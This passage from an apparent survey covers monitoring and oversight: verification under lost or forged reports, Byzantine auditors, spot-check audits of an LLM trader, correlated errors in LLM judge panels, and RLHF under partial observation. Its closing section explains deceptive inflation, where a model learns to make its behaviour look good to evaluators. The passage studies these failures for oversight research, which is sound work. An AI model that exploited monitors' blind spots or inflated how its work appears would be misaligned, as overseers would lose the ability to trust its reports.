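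In one run, the tenants went to the bathroom while the machine was making coffee. A standard monitor that couldn't see the coffee machine treated the missing information as "no coffee" and wrongly reported a violation. Catta and colleagues avoid this error with monitors that distinguish "false" from "not visible", and prove that any "satisfied" or "violated" verdict from these monitors is correct. The monitors may still reach no verdict when full information would support one.

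Of 10,000 randomly generated requirements, the bargaining monitors reached a verdict on 9,020 and standard monitors on 5,760. This is good evidence that sharing information helps, but it doesn't show how much less information monitors share when they bargain than when they share everything, which should settle at least as many requirements.

Trading also works better for monitors with separate goals than for a team with a common goal. To check R3, the Tester needs the deployed version from the Deployer, but the Deployer needs nothing from the Tester to check R2 (encryption is on). If the two could only trade, the Deployer would have no reason to share the version.

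## Relying on reports from others

The Tester checks R3 (the deployed version is the tested version) using a message from the Deployer, which may get lost or name the wrong version. Monitoring research has often assumed that neither happens. For example, El-Hokayem and Falcone (2018), in *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications*, assume that no monitor is malicious and that every message eventually arrives. According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), most work on distributed systems at the time assumed that nodes don't crash and that the network doesn't lose or corrupt messages.

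### When no report arrives

Suppose a release manager sees no part of the system directly but has to say by five o'clock each day whether a version that failed its tests has gone public. The Tester reports every failed test run, and the Deployer reports every deployment. Today the Deployer has reported that version 2 went public, and nothing has arrived from the Tester. The manager can't tell whether version 2 never failed a test or the report of its failure got lost.

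Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, study this problem with an attacker who can delay or block any message but can't forge or alter one. Every report that arrives is therefore true, so a manager who hears of both the failure and the deployment can safely report a violation. An all-clear is harder to justify, because it also depends on what didn't arrive. The paper defines three properties of a monitor:

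- It is *sound* if it never reports a violation when there is none and never gives a silent false all-clear.
- It is *decisive* if it never answers "unknown".
- It is *available* if it answers by every deadline.

A *silent false all-clear* is a verdict of "no violation" that is wrong but presented as resting on complete evidence. Kekatos and colleagues consider this worse than simply missing a violation, because whoever receives the verdict can't distinguish it from a genuine all-clear.

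They prove that no monitor can have all three properties when it takes events from at least two nodes to prove a violation. For the release manager, the proof compares two possible days:

1. On the first day, version 2 fails its tests and goes public. The attacker blocks the Tester's report, so only the Deployer's report arrives.
2. On the second day, version 2 goes public without having failed a test. The Tester has nothing to report, so again only the Deployer's report arrives.
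3. Messages can take any length of time, so the manager can't tell a report that is late or blocked from one that the Tester never sent.
4. At five o'clock the manager must therefore give the same answer on both days. "No violation" is a silent false all-clear on the first day, and "violation" is a false alarm on the second.

The same argument applies to any violation that a finite set of events proves and no later event can undo. If the attacker blocks one event in a minimal set that proves the violation from reaching the monitor, the monitor has the same evidence as if that event had never happened.

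A sound monitor with deadlines must therefore sometimes answer "unknown". To rule out monitors that always answer "unknown", Kekatos and colleagues also want monitors to be *live*, meaning they give the correct verdict within a bounded time whenever no evidence is missing.

The theorem doesn't apply if one node sees everything that matters. An Auditor who sees both the test results and the servers needs no reports, but anyone who relies on the Auditor's verdict still depends on a message. The theorem also doesn't apply if every message arrives within a known time, say one minute, because a minute of silence then proves that the Tester had nothing to report. But if an attacker can still block messages, a time limit can reveal only that a message is missing, not what it contained. Finally, a manager without a deadline can wait for the report, if it eventually arrives.

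### Noticing that evidence is missing

If the Tester numbers its reports and the manager receives numbers 7 and 9, the manager knows that number 8 exists and hasn't arrived. But if the Tester's last report gets lost, no later number reveals the gap. Kekatos and colleagues therefore propose that each node also send a *beacon* at regular intervals, containing the time and the highest number the node has used so far. If the beacon from 16:55 gives 9 as the highest number and the manager has reports 1 to 9, the manager has everything the Tester reported up to 16:55.

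If the manager receives no beacon for too long, it marks the Tester's evidence as unavailable. If the beacon was only late, the only harm is an unnecessary "unknown". The manager needs its own clock because an attacker who stops the Tester from sending messages also blocks any alarm it might send.

The manager still takes some time to notice when the Tester stops sending messages. The scheme accounts for this delay by putting a time on each verdict. For example, the manager reports "no violation up to 16:55", where 16:55 is the latest time up to which it has complete evidence from every node. If the beacons stop, that time stops advancing, and the verdict stays true but becomes less useful over time.

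Kekatos and colleagues tested the scheme on a four-robot surveillance swarm with missions planned by a language model. The swarm as a whole was not allowed to assemble a prohibited package of intelligence, exceed an emission budget or enter a sensitive zone without prior authorisation. The main campaign included a run without faults, one with a lost message and one with a jammed robot, and produced nine incidents. Monitors that each watched one robot gave silent false all-clears for all nine, because the swarm broke the rules even though each robot complied individually. A central monitor that used whatever reports arrived gave three silent false all-clears, and the new scheme gave none.

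The check for missing numbers and the manager's clock catch different failures. Without the check, the scheme gave one silent false all-clear after the lost message and none with the jammed robot, while without the clock it gave none after the lost message and two with the jammed robot.

A further experiment varied what each robot sent. The table counts verdicts over all three kinds of run.

| What each robot sends | Bytes per robot per period | Silent false all-clears | "Unknown" verdicts |
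|---|---|---|---|
| All events and beacons | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Half the events and all beacons | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Beacons only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| All events, no beacons | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Leaving out the beacons saves less than 7% of the traffic and turns about a third of the verdicts into silent false all-clears. With beacons alone, the monitor is never wrong but also never reaches a definite verdict, so having no false all-clears doesn't mean that a monitor is useful.

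The swarm was small, and this experiment simulated the message traffic. The verdicts treated as correct came from running essentially the same checking code on the complete record, so the experiments test whether evidence arrives, not whether the requirements are well written. The main support for the scheme is the proofs, which assume that the robots report honestly.

The manager also has to know who should be reporting. It receives no reports from a robot that has left the swarm or from one that an attacker is jamming, but the jammed robot is still watching its sector, while the departed robot's sector is unwatched unless another robot takes over. In the experiments, a monitor that treated lasting silence as departure gave 24 silent false all-clears. One that treated the robot as still present gave none, but left 27 verdicts open although the robot's departure had already settled them.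 Both problems disappeared when robots announced their departures in the same numbered stream as their other reports.

Reports often travel through a relay. If the relay numbers them and is then destroyed along with reports it hasn't forwarded, its replacement starts a new series and no gap appears in the numbering. In the tests, the loss stayed hidden for the remaining 22 time steps of the mission. When the robots numbered the reports instead, it stayed hidden for seven. Kekatos and colleagues had originally thought this change would be enough, but only dated verdicts removed the false all-clears entirely.

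### When monitors disagree

A team can use several monitors to avoid depending on any one of them. The monitors may have different evidence when they give their verdicts, and verdicts of only "yes" or "no" may not contain enough information to be combined correctly.

*On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring* (Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers, 2014) uses the example of a service that must acknowledge every request and nothing else. Each monitor sees some of the requests and acknowledgements. The monitors can share what they have seen, but any of them may crash, so none can safely wait for another.

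Suppose the team raises an alarm whenever a monitor reports "no". Monitor 1 has seen a request but no acknowledgement. If no other monitor is running, it has to report "no". But monitor 2 may have seen the acknowledgement and be slow to report it. Monitor 1 can't distinguish these situations, so it also reports "no" in the second one and raises a false alarm.

Other ways of combining yes-or-no opinions work for some requirements, but Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no way works for others. The number of different opinions needed depends on how often the correct answer can flip as more monitors contribute evidence. In the example, a first monitor that has seen request 1 makes the state look bad, a second that has seen its acknowledgement makes it look good, a third that has seen request 2 makes it look bad again, and a fourth that has seen the second acknowledgement makes it look good.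 The longest such chain has four steps, so the requirement has an *alternation number* of 4. For every k up to the number of monitors, some requirement with alternation number k needs at least k different opinions, and k + 1 are always enough. Five opinions are therefore enough for these four monitors.

In *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-resilient Runtime Verification* (2022), Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues extended the result from single states to histories. Monitors in runtime verification sometimes use four verdicts: "permanently satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" and "permanently violated". Bonakdarpour and colleagues showed that these four aren't enough for two unreliable monitors checking two separate pairs of requests and acknowledgements.

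Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025) prove in *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* that no number of verdicts is enough for requirements that depend on the order of events in real time, such as "a user who opens a file after someone has finished saving it must see the new text". Monitors that may be delayed by any amount can't reliably tell whether the saving ended before the opening began. If the system timestamps its responses, monitors can solve a weaker version of the problem, in which they may raise an alarm during a correct run as long as they can prove that the system is capable of an incorrect one.

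### When monitors lie

A *Byzantine* monitor may do anything, including hide what it saw, invent events and send conflicting reports to different monitors. In *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026) give the minimum number of monitors that must witness each event for the honest ones to work out exactly what happened. The minimum is t + 1 if up to t monitors may crash but none lies, because at least one witness then survives to report each event. It rises to 2t + 1 if up to t monitors may be Byzantine.

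A small version of their argument shows why two witnesses aren't enough when there may be one liar. Three auditors watch the servers, and at least two of them witness every deployment. Auditor A reports only version 1, B only version 2 and C only version 3. Three explanations fit these reports:

| Liar | Versions that really went public | What the liar did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 3 | Saw both, hid them and invented version 1 |
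| B | 1 and 3 | Saw both, hid them and invented version 2 |
| C | 1 and 2 | Saw both, hid them and invented version 3 |

Even C, an honest auditor who knows that version 3 went public, can't tell whether A invented version 1 or B invented version 2. If three auditors witnessed every deployment, at least two honest auditors would report each real one, and only the liar would report an invented one. The team could then believe any deployment that at least two auditors report.

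Signed records would prevent made-up reports, but two witnesses still wouldn't be enough. If A and B both saw version 1 go public, but B hides this and A's report is late, C sees the same thing as it would if A had crashed and version 1 had never gone public. C can't wait forever for A, so it will reach the wrong conclusion in one of the two cases.

A manager who relies on the auditors' verdicts needs t + 1 matching ones, since up to t auditors may be lying. But more verdicts don't make up for having too few witnesses to the events. Rodríguez and colleagues show that for many requirements an honest auditor can approve only after recovering the complete record, because any missing event could violate the requirement.

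Chainlink, a service that supplies prices to blockchain programs, uses a leader that collects signed price reports from other nodes and decides which ones to include. According to a security analysis, a dishonest leader could shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47% without leaving a detectable trace. The signatures prove that the included reports are genuine, but not that the leader included every report.

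### Certificates that a limited view can check

A team can require whoever makes a claim to attach a certificate that others can check from their partial views, instead of arranging for more witnesses. In computer networks, this approach is known as *proof labelling*, after a 2010 paper by Korman, Kutten and Peleg. Debate between AI systems similarly draws evidence from informed parties.

Suppose each computer in a connected network passes its reports to one neighbour, its *parent*, except for a single *root*, which has no parent. All reports should reach the root, so the parent links must form a *spanning tree*. Each computer has information only about itself and its neighbours. If three computers pass their reports round in a circle, each has a normal parent, so none can detect that the reports never reach the root.

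In the scheme that *A hierarchy of local decision* (2016) describes, every computer receives a certificate containing the root's name and the computer's own distance from the root, counted along the parent links. Each computer then checks three things:

- All its neighbours' certificates name the same root as its own.
- If it has a parent, the parent's distance is one less than its own.
- If it has no parent, its own distance is 0 and the root's name is its own name.

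If the links form a spanning tree, correct certificates pass every check, and if they don't, no set of certificates can pass. The computers therefore don't have to trust whoever issued the certificates. In a circle of three, the distance would have to fall by one at each step, so a computer's distance would have to be three less than itself. If there were two roots, each would need a certificate with its own name, and somewhere between them two neighbours' certificates would name different roots. *What can be certified compactly?* (2022) says that the distance rules out cycles and the root's name ensures that the tree is connected.

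*Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (2026) uses a version in which each computer also checks that its distance differs from each neighbour's by at most one. The certificates then guarantee that every computer has a shortest route to the root.

In a network of a million computers, the name and the distance in these certificates take only about 20 bits each. Certificate size grows like log n for n computers. Certificates for a *minimum* spanning tree, the one with the lowest total edge weight, grow like (log n)², according to *Error-Sensitive Proof-Labeling Schemes* (2017).

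Other properties need very large certificates. Suppose a network has two halves, each with 1,000 computers and a hub. Each hub has a cable to every computer in its half and to the other hub. Both halves must have the same wiring, meaning that two computers in one half share a cable exactly when their counterparts in the other half do. Each half has 499,500 pairs of computers, so its computers can be wired together in 2^499,500 ways.

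If the two hubs' certificates had fewer than 499,500 bits between them, two different wirings, x and y, would share the same pair of hub certificates. A network with its left half wired as x and its right half wired as y could then give each half the certificates from its own valid network. Every computer would see what it sees in one of the two valid networks, so they would all accept even though the halves differ. Two agents need 8 billion bits to compare one-gigabyte files with certainty for the same reason. The certificates never need to be much larger than a map of the whole network, because neighbours can compare their maps and each computer can check its own place on the map.

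### A certificate for R3

A label such as "version 2" is a very small certificate for R3. The Tester and the Deployer can each compare it with the version they see, and if the two versions differ, no label can match both.

The release plan that named version 2 in advance worked in a similar way, but it rejected 48 of the 72 states that meet R3. A label written after the work rejects none of them, because it can name whichever version the team used. No label can do the same for R4 (no outside copy of user data), because R4 depends on something no agent sees.

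With a digital signature, the Deployer can check R3 on its own. The Tester computes a *fingerprint* of the files it tested, a short number calculated from their contents, and signs it with a secret key. The Deployer checks the signature with the Tester's public key, computes the fingerprint of the files on the servers and compares it with the signed one. A 256-bit fingerprint is enough in practice for a program of any size, as long as nobody can find two different files with the same fingerprint.

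The Deployer is now a qualified checker for R3, but only if we count just the states in which the signed record matches what the Tester tested. That match is a known regularity, like the automated pipeline discussed earlier, and the Deployer's verdict can be wrong if the match fails. If somebody steals the Tester's key, or the Tester signs a version it never ran, the Deployer still sees a valid signature and approves.

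The record can also be out of date. A valid signature on version 2 proves that the Tester signed version 2 at some point, but R3 refers to the version the Tester has tested most recently. If the Tester has since moved on to version 3 and the new record hasn't arrived, the Deployer will wrongly approve version 2. To prevent this, the Deployer needs a numbered record and a recent beacon showing that no newer record exists. Its verdict then holds only up to the time of that beacon.

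### Checking only some of the claims

A checker may be able to verify any claim it receives but lack the time to verify them all. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested spot checks with two agents, a Trader and a Risk Manager, both run by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The Trader proposes a trade and attaches four claims, covering its intent, its confidence and whether two measures of risk are within their limits. The Risk Manager audits each proposal with probability q, checking up to four of its claims, chosen at random.

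Their model can also be used to calculate how often audits have to succeed. Suppose the Trader gains V if a forbidden trade goes through and loses L if an audit catches it. If we ignore the small effort of writing the claims, the Trader doesn't gain on average by lying when the probability of detection is at least V/(V + L). With V = 1 and L = 2, this threshold is one third.

The Risk Manager approved more than 96% of borderline trades that obeyed the limits when the proposals had claims attached. Without claims, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited every proposal. Much of this difference arose because the experiment's rules required the Risk Manager to reject borderline proposals that lacked claims. Forbidden trades made up at most 1.2% of approvals in any reported test, even when each audit checked a single claim.

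Bańka and Chudziak's own inequality suggests that the threat of a spot check did not keep the Trader honest, contrary to their conclusion. Their tests of different incentives and audit sizes used q = 0.3, so the probability of detection was at most 0.3, below the one third needed to deter lying in the standard setting and the two thirds needed in the setting with the strongest temptation (V = 2, L = 1). If one of the four claims was false and an audit checked only one, the probability was 0.075. A Trader that followed these incentives would have lied, so the low rate of forbidden trades probably had another cause, such as a tendency of GPT-4.1 not to lie in this setting.

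Audits of a single claim also never found a problem, while 26% of full audits did. If each problem lay in an individual claim, checking one of the four claims at random should have found a problem at least a quarter as often, or in about 6% of audits. Perhaps many of the problems were contradictions between claims, which an audit of one claim can't reveal.

Even if they deter no one, random checks can measure how often claims are false. If more than 1% of a large number of claims are false, 300 random checks have at least about a 95% chance of finding a false one. But random checks are a poor way to find a single false claim. If only one of 10,000 claims is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of including it.

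The experiment also assumed that every audit reveals whether the claims it covers are true. The Risk Manager is therefore qualified to check any claim and is limited only by time.

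## Views that almost suffice and checkers with the same blind spots

Unlike the Risk Manager, many real checkers see most, but not all, of what matters to a requirement. Under the exact definition, such a checker is as unqualified as one that sees nothing, even though its best guess may usually be right.

### The interpretability score

Amornbunchornvej measures how much of a direction v agent j sees with an *interpretability score*:

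> I_j(v) = ‖P_j v‖² / ‖v‖² = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between v and the agent's subspace. The score is 1 if the whole direction lies in the agent's view and 0 if none of it does. Reversing the push or changing its length doesn't affect the score.

The model uses the score only for consent, and a high score for a move doesn't make the agent a good checker of the result. Under the second of the two consent rules, an agent scores the team's total displacement so far instead of the latest step. Suppose agent 1 sees only the first coordinate, and the team moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 0.3). Agent 1 can't see the second step, but the total displacement scores 1/1.09 ≈ 0.92. With a threshold of 0.8, agent 1 would consent, even though it couldn't tell whether the second coordinate was 0.3 or 0.

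For verification, the direction to score is the requirement's weight vector a. R3, which requires the deployed version to be the tested version, has two nonzero weights. The Tester sees one of them, so its score for R3 is 0.5.

### How often the best guess is wrong

To turn a score into an error rate, we need to know how likely each state is. The following model is made up for illustration and doesn't appear in Amornbunchornvej's paper. The coordinates of the state x are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The requirement is ⟨a, x⟩ ≥ 0, where a has length 1 and makes an angle θ with the agent's subspace.

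1. Split a into the part the agent sees and the part it doesn't, so that a = u cos θ + w sin θ. Here u is a unit vector in the agent's subspace and w is a unit vector at right angles to it.
2. Then ⟨a, x⟩ = U cos θ + W sin θ. The agent can compute U = ⟨u, x⟩ but not W = ⟨w, x⟩, and the two are independent standard normal variables.
3. W is as likely to be positive as negative, so the agent's best guess is "met" if U ≥ 0 and "not met" otherwise.
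4. Plot (U, W) as a point in a plane, where every direction from the origin is equally likely. The guess changes at the line U = 0 and the right answer changes at the line U cos θ + W sin θ = 0. These lines cross at angle θ, and the guess is wrong in the two wedges between them, which take up 2θ of the full turn of 2π.

The probability of error is therefore θ/π.

| Interpretability score of a | Angle θ | Error of the best guess |
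|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.8° | 1% |
| 0.99 | 5.7° | 3% |
| 0.88 | 20° | 11% |
| 0.8 | 27° | 15% |
| 0.5 | 45° | 25% |
| 0 | 90° | 50% |

The error falls slowly as the score approaches 1. For small angles it is about √(1 − score)/π, so halving the error requires cutting the unseen share, 1 − score, to a quarter of its current value. An agent that sees 99% of what matters by this measure is still wrong in about one case in 31.

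The agent can lower its error by abstaining when U is close to zero. With a score of 0.8, an agent that answers "unknown" whenever U lies between −0.5 and 0.5 abstains in 38% of cases and errs in about 4% of the rest.

The formula depends on both the score and the form of the requirement. If all 216 states of the web service are equally likely, the Tester's best guess about whether the deployed version is at least as new as the tested one (d ≥ t) is wrong in 22% of them, close to the 25% in the table. R3 has the same weight vector and score, but the Tester's best guess for it is always "not met", which is wrong in a third of the states.

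### When someone chooses the state

These error rates assume that the hidden part of the state is random. Someone who knows the agent's view and its rule can make every guess wrong by choosing a W that has the opposite sign from U and is large enough to outweigh it. The agent's best defence is then to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. This is true whether the score is 0.99 or 0.5.

A high score is still useful if there is a limit on how much the opponent can change the hidden part. If the size of W is at most h, the guess is certain to be right whenever the size of U exceeds h tan θ. To fool the agent, the opponent has to make W about ten times as large as U at a score of 0.99, but only twice as large at 0.8.

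### More checkers or wider views

Suppose a team adds two more checkers with the same view as the first. If all three use the best guess, they give the same answer in every state, so a majority vote is wrong exactly as often as one checker. The extra checkers protect the team against slips, such as one checker misreading its screen, but not against a value of W that misleads all three.

If three checkers each had a 15% error rate and erred independently, their majority would be wrong about 6% of the time (3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³). Their errors could be independent if they were chance slips, but not if they come from what the checkers' shared view leaves out.

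Checkers with different views can do better than independent ones. Suppose the requirement is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0 in the same normal model. An agent that sees only one of the three terms has to guess whether the requirement holds. Its score is 1/3 and its error is 30%.

| Three checkers, each wrong 30% of the time | Error of the team |
|---|---|
| All see the same term and vote | 30% |
| Imaginary checkers with independent errors vote | 22% |
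| Each sees a different term and they vote | 16% |
| Each sees a different term and they add up the terms | 0% |

With different views, the vote fails only when one term outweighs two terms of the opposite sign. If all three agents agree, they are always right, whereas agreement among three copies is no more reliable than one copy's answer. The last row shows pooling, which uses the sizes of the terms as well as their signs.

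### How often language models err together

Developers often have several language models judge the same piece of work and accept the majority verdict. All the models read the same text, so their views, in the sense used here, are identical. The vote can help only if the models judge that text differently.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

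Such errors can distort a judge's verdicts. If a judge compares answers with its own, it approves any wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. They measured the similarity of each pair as

> (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

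where chance agreement takes into account how accurate the two models are. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time already agree on at least 81% of questions. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers of its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those of Llama-3.1-70B, which did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that to establish a cause, somebody would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

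Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel's *effective* number of judges is

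> k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns. When the panel's nine judges all agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

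Human readers also disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so a shared "error" may just be a reading that differs from the majority's. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 judges.

The pattern also holds for recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. Their three-judge panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and their six-judge panel added three Gemini models. The open-weight models, whose parameters are public, were smaller and weaker.

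| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three independent judges who were each right 92% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote, but GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. The panel of 11 had the highest effective number of judges, yet the three strong models were more accurate. On a second benchmark, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the panel of 11 did best. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number summarizes how much independent information a panel provides and doesn't predict the accuracy of its vote.

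Wrong labels in the benchmark could account for part of the high correlation, because accurate judges all appear to err wherever a label is wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges made independent mistakes on 5% of the pairs, their apparent errors would still have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the result for a panel based on the open-weight models. Those models err so often that a few bad labels matter little, which isn't true of judges that disagree with only 8% of the labels.

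There is a similar result in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

### What a correlation leaves out

Two panels of checkers can have the same pairwise correlations but fail together at different rates. Suppose each of three checkers is wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. The three are never all wrong at once if the number of wrong checkers is always even, but they are all wrong a quarter of the time if that number is always odd.

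Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often every model gets the same problem wrong. Voting cannot recover the right answer in those cases because no model has given it. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong.

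The most useful measure of a checker is how often it accepts the actual errors of the agent it reviews, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because if that agent is wrong 5% of the time, a checker that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors.

Choosing a checker from another company doesn't reliably solve this. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the judge it replaced. The gain from replacing the judge ranged from 3 percentage points, in the set-up where the auditor's and judge's errors were most similar, to 10 points, where they were least similar. That comparison covered only six set-ups.

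### Giving each verifier its own aspect

A developer can also try to make checkers differ by telling each one what to look for. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) built a pool of 20 "aspect verifiers" from two small models. The verifiers differed in what they checked, such as logic or factual accuracy, and in how they checked it, such as going through the solution step by step. A language model wrote 16 candidate solutions to each problem, each verifier approved or rejected every candidate, and the system chose the candidate with the most approvals. With a selection of these verifiers, Gemini-1.5-Flash solved 66% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 52.7% in a single attempt and 59% when the system chose its most common answer.

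Lifshitz and colleagues also compared using different verifiers with running the single best verifier the same number of times. Using different verifiers did better in seven of eight comparisons, often by a point or two. In the eighth, on a test of graduate-level science, repeating the best verifier gave 55%, compared with 49% for different ones. That test had only 100 questions, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

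Varying the instructions made a clearer difference in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026). Twelve prompts for finding different faults in a proof did better than the best prompt repeated 12 times, and better than one long prompt combining all twelve. Kohli, by contrast, gained nothing by rewording the question, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike. A likely reason is that the proof prompts directed the models to different faults, while Kohli's variants all asked for the same judgement.

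Using different methods of checking can help too. *Theoria* (2026) compared three checkers, one that examines each step of an argument as a rewriting of the previous step and two that judge the argument as a whole. At least one checker went wrong on 15 problems, but all three went wrong on only two of those. To benefit from this, a team still needs a rule for deciding which checker to believe when they disagree.

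In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a Gemini verifier approved supposed solutions to an open mathematical problem on three of 12 occasions, and a GPT verifier rejected all three, preventing three false announcements. But the GPT verifier never approved anything in the experiment, so a checker that rejected every proof without reading it would have done just as well.

Voting also helps somewhat when models write software. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. The paper also describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) recommends comparing any such group with its strongest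 member, because common measures of diversity largely reflect the members' accuracy.

Aspect verifiers resemble a team that divides its requirements among qualified checkers, but the two need different rules for combining verdicts. In one of Lifshitz and colleagues' examples, five verifiers vote three to two against a wrong solution. The one that checks unit conversions approves it because the problem contains no units. If the only mistake had been in the units, the unit checker might have been the only one to object, and the other four would have outvoted it. Voting makes sense when several checkers judge the same requirement, but when only one checker is qualified to judge a requirement, its "not met" has to block the release. In the web service, for example, approval from the Coder and the Deployer shouldn't override the Tester's report that the tests failed.

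Aspect verifiers, too, differ only in what they pay attention to, because they all read the same solution. This may be enough for a mathematical proof, since everything needed to judge its validity is on the page. But suppose 20 verifiers check the web service by reading a release report that wrongly states that encryption is on. The security verifier has no more access to the server settings than the other 19, so it will approve the report unless something else in it looks wrong.

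## Overseers who see less than the system they judge

A person who oversees an AI agent often works from the agent's own report, like the 20 verifiers with their release report, and never looks at the server settings. The overseer can go wrong for two reasons. With an *observation gap*, the overseer doesn't have enough information to tell whether the work meets the requirement. With a *skill gap*, the information is sufficient, but the overseer lacks the ability or time to work out the answer.

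*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) distinguishes skill gaps from observation gaps. Its example of a skill gap is an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which an evaluator may be able to read in full without being competent to judge whether it is correct. It illustrates an observation gap with an early OpenAI experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Anyone can tell a grasped ball from an ungrasped one, but the evaluators sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because the video didn't show the difference.

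An overseer has only a skill gap if an expert with unlimited time, seeing exactly what the overseer sees, could always give the right verdict. Such an overseer is, by definition, a qualified checker. Scalable oversight tries to close both the skill gap and the gap in what the overseer sees, but the theory of views applies only to the gap in what the overseer sees.

A lack of time can count as a skill gap or an observation gap, depending on how the overseer's view is defined. Someone with an hour to review a 10,000-line log will base the verdict on a few hundred lines. If the view is the whole log, this is a skill gap, and more time would fix it. If the view is only the lines read, it is an observation gap, and the results below apply.

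### Training on what looks good

Developers train many language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two examples of a model's behaviour and choose the better one, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and developers then train the model to maximise that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what this process teaches a model when the people see only part of what it did.

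In this model, s is the full history of what happened and G(s) is its true value to the evaluator, the sum of the rewards of the states it passes through. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s) and has beliefs about which histories could have produced it. When comparing two observations, the evaluator tends to choose the one with the higher expected value, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger.

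If evaluators saw everything, the frequencies of their choices would determine G up to a constant, which doesn't affect what the AI should do. With partial views, standard RLHF learns a different function:

> G_obs(s) = the average of G over the histories that the evaluator thinks could lie behind O(s)

The AI therefore learns to produce histories that look good. A history's *overestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each error is zero if there is no such excess.

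Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures. Both compare a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, with a reference policy.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and looks better.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and is actually worse.

Overjustification means sacrificing too much to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work he did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Deceptive inflation requires only that the policy gain from the evaluator's false beliefs, not that it intend to deceive.

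They prove that if RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best, at least one of these failures occurs. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs its average apparent value. Then

> J_obs − J = average overestimation error − average underestimation error

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than a truly best policy that RLHF rejects, so J_obs − J is larger for the selected policy. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

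### The installation log

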